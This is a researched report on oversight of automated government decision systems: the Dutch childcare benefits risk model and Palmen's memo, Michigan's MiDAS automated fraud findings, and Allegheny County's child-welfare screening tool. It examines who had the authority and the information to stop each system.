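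Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) states that parents whom the system selected had their benefits suspended. According to the ministry, people already receiving a benefit kept their existing payments and waited only for the increase they had requested. New applicants sometimes waited months for any money. Even if the software's selection did not itself suspend existing payments, a family may not have been protected for long. A checker who found a document missing could stop the benefit and reclaim it, and the ministry admits that the agency sometimes lost the documents itself.

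One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The builders included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the forms. A dual national with a Dutch passport scored the same on this indicator as any other Dutch citizen. Staff on CAF cases did look up second nationalities, so headlines such as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) fit the fraud investigations better than the model.

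| | CAF investigations | Risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Suspicions about an intermediary | A monthly score |
| Who came under scrutiny | The intermediary, then its clients as a group | Individual applicants |
| First effect on parents | In CAF 11, payments stopped | A new payment or an increase had to wait |
| Use of nationality | Staff requested first and second nationalities | Lack of Dutch nationality raised the score |

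The model and the CAF investigations were not completely separate. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that CAF investigations at Toeslagen had not used the model. It corrected this four months later in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). Staff had added risk scores to the files of a team that screened signs of abuse and helped to start CAF investigations. This does not show how many parents came under suspicion partly because of a score.

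### Palmen's memo

In 2021 the ministry hired the accounting firm PwC to trace what had happened to Palmen's warning. For its report, *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), PwC interviewed 38 current and former staff and ministers and searched the digital files of 53. One member of the 2017 management team refused to talk to the investigators.

Palmen moved to Toeslagen from the traditional side of the tax administration in September 2016. She was its first *vaktechnisch coördinator*, an adviser on professional and legal standards. Toeslagen had almost nobody with such advanced expertise in its operational teams, and her managers had not settled where her post belonged. At first she worked between the management team and its four departments. Around the new year, shortly before she wrote her memo, she learned that her managers had decided to place the post inside one department,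 no longer directly under a member of the management team. She disagreed, and this was one of the reasons she left in May 2017.

In late 2016, after the National Ombudsman announced an investigation, a manager had asked her to look at how the agency was coordinating CAF 11. On March 8, 2017, the Council of State rejected Toeslagen's appeal against one of the CAF 11 parents. The judges found that the agency had stopped the parent's benefit without due care and against the rules on suspending payments. They upheld an award of 7,112 euros for the first eight months of 2014. This broke with earlier rulings, under which a parent who had not paid her full share lost the whole year's benefit.

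Palmen wrote her advice two days later. She thought the case against the childminding agency itself was strong, but that Toeslagen had damaged it by stopping the parents' benefits on the wrong legal basis and violating several principles of law. She asked how it had been possible to start an investigation without work instructions, to stop the benefits of 300 people in this way, and to leave their objections unaddressed for two years. She wrote that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly (*laakbaar*).

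She proposed that Toeslagen uphold the parents' complaint and offer them compensation through a settlement agreement, in which the parents would give up further objections and appeals. She also advised the managers to rethink the agency's procedures. She warned that the matter would escalate to the state secretary, the junior minister in charge, if they did not adopt the recommendations she expected from the Ombudsman. PwC's summary of the memo does not mention the risk model.

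### What the management team did with it

Palmen emailed the memo to her manager on March 13, and the manager forwarded it to a colleague on the team. The colleague replied that the consequences of "our uncoordinated actions" were alarming, that this would become an exceptionally big issue, and that the director had to know as soon as possible.

The colleague also wanted to change the sentence in which Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal to the Council of State, and that she would have advised against it. The colleague proposed writing instead that the agency could or should have made a different choice. This was milder than the editing that removed averaging from the Robodebt proposal, because Palmen's legal criticism stayed in. But the text the director received no longer showed that the agency had gone to court without asking its own adviser.

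The team briefly discussed the memo at an away-day the next day, along with the court ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation. Away-days had no fixed agenda. The minutes mention the ruling and a plan for a working group, but not the memo. Nobody sent the memo to the team's secretary, so it never entered the archive. It also had no date, author, addressee or signature. The director did not discuss it with his superior, the director-general of the tax administration, because he wanted to wait for the Ombudsman's findings.

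The working group met on March 16 and 23 and kept no minutes. Palmen could attend only the second meeting. The group rejected her settlement agreement, arguing that it would disadvantage parents by taking away their right to appeal. It wanted to reassess each case instead and required parents to send evidence for this. Two meetings with a lawyer for some of the parents followed in April and May. The lawyer wanted one settlement for all her clients and additional damages. She objected to handing over more documents because the agency had not answered earlier ones and had argued over what counted as proof. Toeslagen replied that the law did not allow a collective deal. The talks collapsed in June, resumed after the Ombudsman's critical report in August, and ended for good in September.

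The managers told PwC that this, together with a review of procedures that produced new process charts in June 2018, was a response to the memo. Two members of parliament, Inge van Dijk and Pieter Omtzigt, examined PwC's report for the finance committee and strongly disagreed. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), they found no serious follow-up and called the team's handling of the warning a failure by officials. They noted that the agency had done the opposite of what Palmen advised and kept litigating for years.

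The working group had a reasonable argument about the right to appeal, and a successful reassessment could have been worth more than a settlement, but these parents had a lawyer who could judge that for them. The talks ended because of the demand for more paperwork. The ministry's best defense of the continued litigation is that the Council of State did not abandon the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. That explains why the agency expected to win, but not why managers who knew they had handled some cases incorrectly, and said so in their notes, left the solution to a group that seldom reported back to them.

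Aukje de Vries, the state secretary at the time of the parliamentary review, conceded that more action in March 2017 could have prevented much misery (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). At the committee's debate, she said that nothing more seemed to have happened after the working group, and that PwC's investigation did not make clear why (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023).

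Palmen had the information, but she could not require anyone to act on it. With a veto, she could have halted the appeals and recoveries in the CAF 11 cases in March 2017. But Toeslagen had stopped these parents' benefits more than two years before she arrived, and had already abandoned soft stops in mid-2016. Preventing the original stops would have required someone with a veto in her post in 2014.

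### How the memo surfaced again

The memo stayed inside Toeslagen for more than two years. In spring 2019, after another defeat at the Council of State, a team leader reviewed the CAF 11 file and found that the investigation had not met the standards in the tax administration's own audit handbook. The records were scattered and incomplete, and they did not justify what Toeslagen had done to the parents. When the state secretary, Menno Snel, heard this on June 4, he wondered whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. An official who knew Palmen asked her, and she sent the memo the same day.

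Staff mentioned the 2017 warning in draft factsheet number 6, part of a set for the state secretary. On June 5 one official asked another not to circulate the memo further or save it in the ministry's document system. The official who made the request later said it was meant to keep the reconstruction of events clean. On June 7 a factsheet on a different subject replaced number 6. PwC found no clear explanation for the replacement. Interviewees thought colleagues had dropped the reference because the warning had not reached the top of the organization in 2017.

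What top officials knew about the memo is still disputed. In 2021, RTL Nieuws and Trouw alleged that two senior officials had lied under oath about it, according to NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation*. PwC found no sign that either official had received the memo, although both had been sent the draft factsheet that referred to it. A member of the 2017 management team wrote in an October 2020 email that the director-general and the state secretary had agreed to the follow-up in 2017. That manager refused an interview, and none of the people PwC interviewed confirmed the claim.

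In 2018 auditors searched a shared drive for CAF 11 documents by file and folder name. They missed the memo because Palmen's copy was on her personal drive and the others were mostly in mailboxes. Government auditors learned of it two days before they published a report in March 2020 and left it out because it added nothing new on the question they were examining. In August, Palmen sent it to the official collecting documents for the parliamentary inquiry. The official did not pass it on, because the inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone higher.

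That criterion suited an inquiry into what ministers and top officials knew, but it also excluded warnings that middle managers had kept to themselves. Members of parliament eventually found the reference in the old draft factsheet and asked for the memo by name. The House received a redacted copy on October 20, 2020, and the inquiry got the full text eight days later. By then 24 officials had received it by email.

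Van Dijk and Omtzigt thought it extremely unlikely that so many people had overlooked the memo, even allowing for bad archiving. They thought the tax administration's attitude to openness had contributed. De Vries attributed the failures mainly to the terms of each search and, in one case, to an omission that did not appear deliberate. She regretted that officials who had the memo in 2018 did not offer it to the auditors. A conspiracy isn't needed to explain the known facts, since each official could have decided that the memo fell outside the request they were handling.

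### Who could have stopped the risk model?

Toeslagen's management team had the authority to stop the model, and eventually did. In November 2019 the agency moved its checkers to a growing backlog of objections and complaints, so it no longer needed the model's monthly selection. This first step toward stopping the model had little to do with its faults. In July 2020 the team shut the model down permanently because it did not comply with European privacy law. The agency had not adequately described the privacy risks, or its measures against them, in the required impact assessment. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the team approved that assessment in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

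The data specialists who built the model could add and remove indicators. They removed nationality from the childcare version in October 2018 and from the housing version after April 2019 because it had lost most of its predictive value, not because of legal concerns. They regularly evaluated the model's technical performance, but the ministry concedes that the agency did not reflect enough on the model's purpose and overall results. An attempt to do so in 2018 achieved little. The checkers could not easily notice a pattern because the agency hid the scores from them.

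The ministry's two letters on the model describe no role for the data protection officer in its history. European law protects this in-house adviser from dismissal for doing the job but does not give the officer the power to halt a system. The 2021 letter mentions the officer only in a promise to involve them in a successor model. There also seems to have been no release gate. Amnesty found that the tax authorities had not assessed the risks to human rights before they started using the model (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

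In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the model's nationality indicator and, after hearing Toeslagen's explanation, said that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The indicator stayed in the model for another five years. In April 2017, a month after Palmen's memo, the data protection authority received a tip that Toeslagen was recording dual nationalities in spreadsheets and might be using nationality to select people for checks. The tax administration replied in July that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not select people by nationality. Toeslagen's director admitted only in April 2019 that this answer was wrong or incomplete. "We were misled several times," the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told reporters, according to NL Times.

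In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that Toeslagen had broken the law in three ways: it kept Dutch applicants' second nationalities, used nationality in its risk model, and used nationality to look for organized fraud. The authority also judged the last two practices discriminatory and concluded that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive information in the model. The management team shut the model down that same month, after the authority had inspected the agency on site twice, so outside pressure probably influenced the decision, as it did when Robodebt ended.

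The data protection authority later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that in 2018 the tax administration still held dual-nationality data on 1.4 million Dutch citizens, four years after it should have deleted them. The ministry's analysis found that staff manually checked about 79,000 people whom the model selected between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. The figure is not a count of the scandal's victims, because it includes housing benefit and many of the people checked may have suffered only a delay.

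In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged the government to stop large-scale data-driven profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Six years earlier, a Dutch court had ruled against SyRI, another system for detecting welfare fraud.

### Palmen takes over

The cabinet had already decided to compensate the parents when it fell after the parliamentary inquiry's report. Several state secretaries oversaw the compensation before Palmen herself took over in December 2024. DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024) reported that she had urged ministers in 2017 to compensate all the victims. PwC's reconstruction supports a narrower claim, since her memo concerned the CAF 11 parents and there is no evidence that it left Toeslagen before June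 2019.

As state secretary she had the authority she had lacked as an adviser, but she now depended on her officials to pass information up to her. In September 2025 staff at Toeslagen wrote an internal memo about parents who wanted to know whether the agency had once labeled them as acting with intent or gross negligence, a label that had barred people from repaying in installments. Under an internal working arrangement, the agency did not routinely give these parents the documents behind the label. The staff warned that this conflicted with the agency's legal duty to provide information and would not survive an appeal.

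Palmen's ministry told RTL Nieuws that the memo never reached her, de Kruif reported in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*. A spokesperson said officials had considered the memo in internal discussions and concluded that the practice complied with the law. Lawyers for the parents said the agency was still withholding the documents, even from parents who asked for them explicitly.

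## Who could have stopped Michigan's automated fraud decisions?

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software that could accuse people of fraud, fine them and take their tax refunds without any employee looking at their files. The agency later acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people in this way. The director who took over in April 2014 had the authority to switch off the automatic findings from her first day, and she did so 16 months later.

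The software was called MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. According to the news site Bridge Michigan, the state's main aim when it asked for bids in 2010 was to cut the agency's costs. After the recession, Michigan owed the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment insurance. Auditors wanted the agency to be tougher because they thought its employees' reluctance to allege fraud might have led to overpayments of $158 million to $278 million over three years. The software company FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, and the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions managed the project.

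### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The fullest account of MiDAS comes from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by people accused of fraud, especially the two rulings that Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in December 2020 and March 2021.

A case usually started when a former employer disputed someone's claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between the benefits a person had received and the wages employers had reported for that quarter. The software spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, the same error as Robodebt's income averaging but over a shorter period. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency divided this by 13 and claimed that he had earned $723.62 in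 every week of the quarter, including those when he was out of work.

MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "No". What counted was the next question, which asked why the person believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. None of the eight was that they had met the requirements. Judge Batchelder of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, set out the consequences in her dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023):

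| Answer | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or certified the claim | Fraud |
| The pay had not arrived yet, the person reported net instead of gross pay, misunderstood the rules, or thought the employer reported earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No answer by the deadline | Fraud |

These rules, which the agency called logic trees, could not establish whether someone meant to deceive, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. Most of the automatic findings were against people who did not answer the questionnaire within the 10 to 14 days allowed, and many of them probably never saw it. MiDAS searched six years of records, so it sent the questionnaire to people who had long since stopped claiming benefits, some of whom had moved. Others got a generic email telling them to check an online account they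 no longer used. The questionnaire did not contain the word "fraud".

After a fraud finding, MiDAS billed people for the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest of 1 percent a month. An agency official testified that the penalty in most other states was 10 to 15 percent. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the lawsuit, owed 7,095 dollars in benefits and 28,380 dollars in penalties because she had not responded. She had 30 days to appeal. If people missed that deadline and didn't pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish their wages. It was hard to reach anyone who could explain the debt, and Undark reports that in one month of 2014 the agency didn't answer about 90 percent of more than 260,000 calls.

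### Did it help to have staff involved?

The agency later reviewed about 50,000 fraud findings from this period, affecting some 40,000 people. MiDAS had made more than 20,000 of these findings without human involvement. Undark reports that 93 percent of the roughly 22,000 automatic findings the agency checked were wrong.

The origin of the 93 percent figure is unclear. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributed it to the state's Auditor General, while Undark attributes it to the agency's own review. In March 2021 the district court noted that the state had never produced the audit report cited in the lawsuit, and that the plaintiffs had taken the figure from news articles. But the agency admitted to about 20,000 false accusations, which implies a similar rate of around 90 percent.

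The other 28,000 or so findings had "some level of staff involvement", according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. Undark puts the error rate for this group at 44 percent, and says the agency eventually reversed about two-thirds of all the findings.

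Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as the fully automatic ones. That doesn't prove that staff prevented errors, because nobody assigned the cases at random and employees may have handled different kinds of cases. Staff involvement could also be minimal. Employees opened both cases against Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, but MiDAS then moved each from pending to closed within seconds, according to case logs that mark its automatic steps "batch."

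Michelle Davison's case had far more human involvement. Employees' names appear beside every step in the relevant period except one. The agency still found that she had committed fraud, after she didn't answer a questionnaire sent to an address where she says she no longer lived. Staff who made findings themselves applied the same logic trees as the software, so a missing answer led them to the same result. Davison won a late appeal in 2017.

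The agency's reasons for its reversals also suggest that the rules were a bigger problem than who applied them. In 72 percent of the reversed cases that had involved staff, the original finding relied on averaged wages. In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which an employee could perhaps have done before accusing them. But a reversal doesn't always mean the claimant owed nothing, because the agency dropped findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to cooperate.

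### Warnings inside the agency

Sharon Moffett-Massey became director six months after MiDAS went live. She had the final say over forms, procedures and changes to the system, and received updates at least every two weeks. Her name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under "authorized by". She testified that she had known of no issues beyond "a hiccup here or there". MiDAS may have looked like a success to her. In its first quarter, Bridge Michigan reports, the system recovered 63 million dollars in overpayments, twice as much as in the quarter before.

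Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had run the agency until 2011 and later headed its policies and procedures group, gave the clearest internal warning. He testified that he had repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees for fraud, because a fraud finding needed substantial evidence, and that his advice "went unheeded". The district court could not tell whether he had warned Moffett-Massey, her predecessor Steve Arwood, or both.

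Geskey could only advise, like Palmen and the Australian lawyers. Their written advice survives, but the evidence for his warning is weaker because it comes from what he said years later as a defendant. He acknowledged that he had not reviewed the legality of averaging or of certain forms. Clay Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, testified that he and Geskey had looked into whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and "did not find that to be the case".

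The public record contains few other internal warnings. The published rulings mention no objection from a programmer or data analyst. According to Undark, the litigation involves more than a million documents, including internal emails, so there may be more warnings that are not public.

Claims staff had once informally limited fraud accusations. CSG told the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture", in which employees were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. In 2013, the year MiDAS launched, a state budget eliminated more than 500 of the agency's jobs. Undark reports that the agency laid off hundreds of people who had investigated fraud claims.

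The employees who collected the money had even less power. Debra Singleton ran the collections unit but could not stop a collection. Her staff could negotiate payment plans with callers, but anyone who wanted to dispute the fraud finding had to hang up and call customer service. She testified that she did not know about the problems with MiDAS until 2017. Staff in the bankruptcy unit assembled files so the attorney general's office could oppose canceling people's debts, but they had no procedure for checking whether the fraud findings were valid.

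### Did the vendors stand in the way?

FAST configured almost all of MiDAS and trained the agency's staff to use it. But Tierney testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees, and CSG's chief executive said his company had no power to set policy or operate the software. Nothing in the court rulings suggests that Moffett-Massey needed either company's permission to switch off the automatic findings.

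As a safeguard, CSG had proposed that MiDAS only recommend a decision, which an examiner would then review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing with the software would have been easier than overruling it, but a person would have looked at each case. CSG also advised the agency to say clearly on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud and to state how much money was at stake. The agency did neither, though it did adopt CSG's advice to average wages when it lacked better information. CSG's position was inconsistent, since the specification it helped write required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

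CSG's progress reports also contained warnings about the data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* (2017), a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes two from 2014. The reports mostly praised MiDAS, but in May CSG wrote that the original documents were often no longer available for cases transferred from the old computer system. In September it wrote that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS. An attentive reader could have concluded that MiDAS was making accusations based on incomplete evidence.

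Dependence on FAST became a bigger obstacle when the state wanted to change the rest of the system. Steve Gray, a law professor who had helped expose the false accusations, became the agency's director in 2019 and thought MiDAS needed an overhaul. During the pandemic, the agency asked FAST for more than 150 program changes. Gray conceded in 2020 that the state was not well placed to replace the company when its contract expired that August. Bridge Michigan reported that as late as March 2020, a claimant who had made a mistake could face a fraud accusation for choosing "I needed the money". The state later hired Deloitte to build a replacement system, which it planned to introduce by 2025.

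### The judges who saw the errors

People who appealed in time could get a hearing before an administrative law judge, and some of these judges identified the fault early. On April 29, 2014, Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a finding against Robert Kester and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Kester had truthfully reported that he quit his job, and the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. In July, Judge Nancy Bondar wrote in another case that MiDAS had been unable to read the information. In January 2015, Judge Elizabeth Haugen explained that a form a claimant had faxed to the agency went into a filing system whose scanned documents MiDAS could not read.

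The agency therefore had the information from the month Moffett-Massey took over, although it is unclear whether anyone passed these decisions on to her. Like the Australian tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, the judges could reverse the finding in front of them but could not stop MiDAS from repeating the mistake. Most of the accused never reached a judge, because they missed the deadline or did not know about the finding.

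According to Batchelder's dissent, the agency began sending judges its reasons for fraud findings without telling the claimants who had appealed. When some judges expressed concern, she writes, the agency removed them from fraud appeals. If her account is right, the agency could influence who reviewed its findings, and this weakened the judges' independence.

### Who switched off the automatic findings?

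Moffett-Massey ended the automated fraud decisions in August 2015, and the Free Press investigation gives August 7 as the last day. She testified that employees had told her MiDAS was treating problems such as late filing as fraud, which she had not seen before. Lawson found no evidence contradicting her. He noted that the earliest correspondence on record between the agency and the U.S. Department of Labor about automatic decisions dates from September, after the shutdown.

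The agency was already under outside pressure, however. Several residents and the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, had sued in April 2015. Gray, then a law professor, and a colleague had sent the Department of Labor a report on MiDAS. Gray said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that he had tried to contact the agency and got no response. Batchelder was skeptical of the official explanation, writing that the agency had stopped "purportedly" because it discovered false findings.

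Moffett-Massey's next step is fairly consistent with her own account. When a federal official warned her on September 4 that an automated system is not allowed to determine fraud, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the rules. Geskey drafted the agency's defense, although he had earlier objected to the logic trees. So her reason for stopping the automatic findings was probably not that she thought they were illegal. The reports from her staff may have been enough, but four months of litigation had given her another reason to stop. In November the Department of Labor concluded that the agency had violated federal law in six ways.

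The shutdown prevented new automatic findings but left the old ones in force, and the agency kept trying to collect on them. In January 2017, it went to court to prevent Cahoo from clearing her debt through bankruptcy. About a month later, it issued a new decision in her case, and it reversed the fraud finding that year. The agency had accused Carmelita Colvin in 2014, but a judge didn't dismiss her case until early 2020. In the meantime, she lost the chance of a job at a sheriff's office because of the fraud charge and the debt.

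### Who paid, and who was liable?

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled the 2015 lawsuit in early 2017. According to the district court, it agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the findings. Under the agreement, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), employers would also have to provide wage records showing the week in which a person earned the money, and collection would wait until any appeal was over. The agency later reported that it had repaid $21 million. State legislators reduced the penalties in 2017, and Michigan law now prohibits fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

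Another group of claimants sued for the wider damage to their finances. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violations of the state constitution. The vote was 4–3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the state settled for $20 million and that a court approved the deal in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared the money, receiving an average of less than $7,000 each.

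In 2019 the Sixth Circuit rejected the officials' argument that the software had caused the harm, observing that "MiDAS did not create itself". But the plaintiffs still had to prove what each official had done. In March 2021 Lawson dismissed the claims against Singleton and two other managers. He also ruled that Geskey could not be held responsible for the logic trees, because Geskey had warned the person in charge and the plaintiffs could not say what else he should have done. Lawson left a jury to decide whether Geskey and Moffett-Massey were liable for the inadequate questionnaires and notices.

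They never faced that jury because in June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted both of them qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The state had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of the four remaining plaintiffs, and each had a chance to appeal before it took any money. The majority found no precedent that clearly made the notices unlawful in those circumstances, though it called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". Batchelder argued that the harm occurred as soon as the agency declared people guilty, before they had a proper chance to answer.

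FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson rejected that defense and ruled that a jury could find both FAST and CSG partly responsible, even though the agency had the final say over MiDAS. The claims against the two companies were still pending when the Sixth Circuit granted the director immunity.

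## How much control do Allegheny County's analysts and call screeners have over its screening tool?

Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect, to help decide which families to investigate. Unlike Michigan's MiDAS, the tool cannot act without an employee. Supervisors make the final decisions and often reject its recommendations, but they can only do so one family at a time. The county's leadership decides what the tool predicts, which records it uses and which scores call for an investigation. The county's descriptions of the tool don't identify anyone who can suspend it.

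### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. For other allegations, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, staff can open an investigation or dismiss the report. These reports make up about four-fifths of the total and are the only ones the tool can influence.

A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in the county's databases and recommends whether to investigate. The screener then runs the tool and passes everything to a supervisor. According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the score estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. It runs from 1 to 20, and each step covers a twentieth of the cases, ranked by predicted risk. A score of 20 puts a child in the 5 percent with the highest predicted risk,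 but it doesn't by itself mean that removal is likely.

The developers built the model using nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and about 800 pieces of information that the county already held, such as earlier reports and criminal records. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. Staff saw the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the family.

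Under the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made investigation the default. The report was labeled "mandatory screen-in", and only a supervisor could dismiss it, after documenting the reasons. By 2024 the county had renamed this the "high-risk protocol", limited it to households with a child under 16, and added a "low-risk protocol" for scores of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven. Under both protocols, staff see the label instead of the number, and the software preselects the decision to investigate or dismiss, which supervisors may override. Investigators never see the score, so it can't directly affect what they conclude about the family.

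### Who can change or suspend the tool?

The county took more care over this system than the agencies behind Robodebt or MiDAS took over theirs. In 2014 it invited competing proposals and chose an academic team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. It commissioned an ethics review from two outside scholars, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a consulting firm then studied how the county had introduced the tool, and a Stanford researcher studied its effects. The department has its own analytics team and gives data to outside researchers. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool as public, unlike a privately owned product that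 agencies in several other states have used.

Allegheny County DHS (2019) credits the Stanford evaluation with helping to bring about a second version of the tool in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), by the developers Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, lists changes to the target, the data and the surrounding policy. The county stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. It also stopped using public assistance records and started using birth records. It added the type of allegation to the model because screeners had wanted it there, so their advice changed the model at least once.

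In its 2024 paper, the county says only that the policy changes were "driven by leadership" and reflected input from frontline staff and the department's analyses. It does not identify the official who decides or say whether the analytics team could halt the tool on its own. That account would fail the test Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, which requires a named person and a stop that someone has used or tested. The county has revised the tool, but its accounts do not describe anyone suspending it. In October 2026, four years after Oregon dropped a comparable tool, the county's website still described Allegheny's as in use.

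### A fault that showed screeners the wrong scores

From August 2016 until December 2017, a technical fault gave screeners incorrect scores for some reports because certain database queries returned zero when the family's records contained something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether people can tell when a score is wrong. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into a real child abuse hotline themselves. They recalculated the scores screeners should have seen and compared both sets with the screeners' decisions, using data covering 11,802 reports.

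Staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, and only around 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since the county provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

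Families with inflated scores got less protection because, except at the top of the scale, staff were not much less likely to investigate them. Staff investigated 66 percent of the reports that the tool labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of the subset that should not have had that label. Even the lower figure was above the rate of about 45 percent for all reports in the study. Some of these families may have warranted an investigation anyway, since most of the errors were small.

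Screeners could compensate because they still had the original records, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. That experience may become less common. Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues met when they visited the hotline had never worked there without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job without them.

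The screeners who corrected these errors apparently did not realize that the errors had a common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. Instead, the screeners saw only scores that looked too low for particular families and dealt with them one at a time. The researchers praise the county for disclosing the problem but don't explain who discovered it or when, so it is unclear whether anyone had the chance to suspend the tool earlier.

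### Did overrides reduce racial disparities?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff's actual decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool alone. It assumed that the county would then have investigated every report with a score of 15 or more. Under that assumption, the county would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children. Staff using the tool investigated 61.8 and 52.8 percent, which cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 9.

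On April 19, 2022, ten days before the conference at which this paper appeared, county employees told the researchers that they should have used different data. The identification numbers for children contained errors, for example, and the county had a better way to exclude families with open cases. It sent new files on April 27. Two days later Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, published a second set of results:

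| Share of children investigated | Original data: Black / white (gap) | County's new data: Black / white (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% (11.3 points) | 50.5% / 42.7% (7.8 points) |
| Tool alone, hypothetically | 71.0% / 51.0% (20.0 points) | 67.9% / 50.0% (17.9 points) |
| Staff using the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% (9.0 points) | 50.2% / 43.1% (7.1 points) |

The new data supported the main result, but not the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the new data, and the researchers no longer thought they could say which was better.

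The new data also weaken the comparison in a way the researchers don't discuss. They had chosen the cutoff of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as staff opened. With the county's files, it would have led to investigations of about 59 percent of the Black and white children, while staff investigated 47 percent. A stricter cutoff would be fairer to the tool, but the "mandatory" label alone, which requires a score of 18, applied to 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. That gap of 11.7 percentage points is still wider than the one staff produced.

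An article in City Journal called the whole comparison strange, since officials never use the tool without human input. That's true, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the policy they tested is hypothetical. Its value is in showing how much the outcome depended on people being willing to disagree. (A gap in investigation rates isn't automatically unfair either, because children in one group may face greater risks.)

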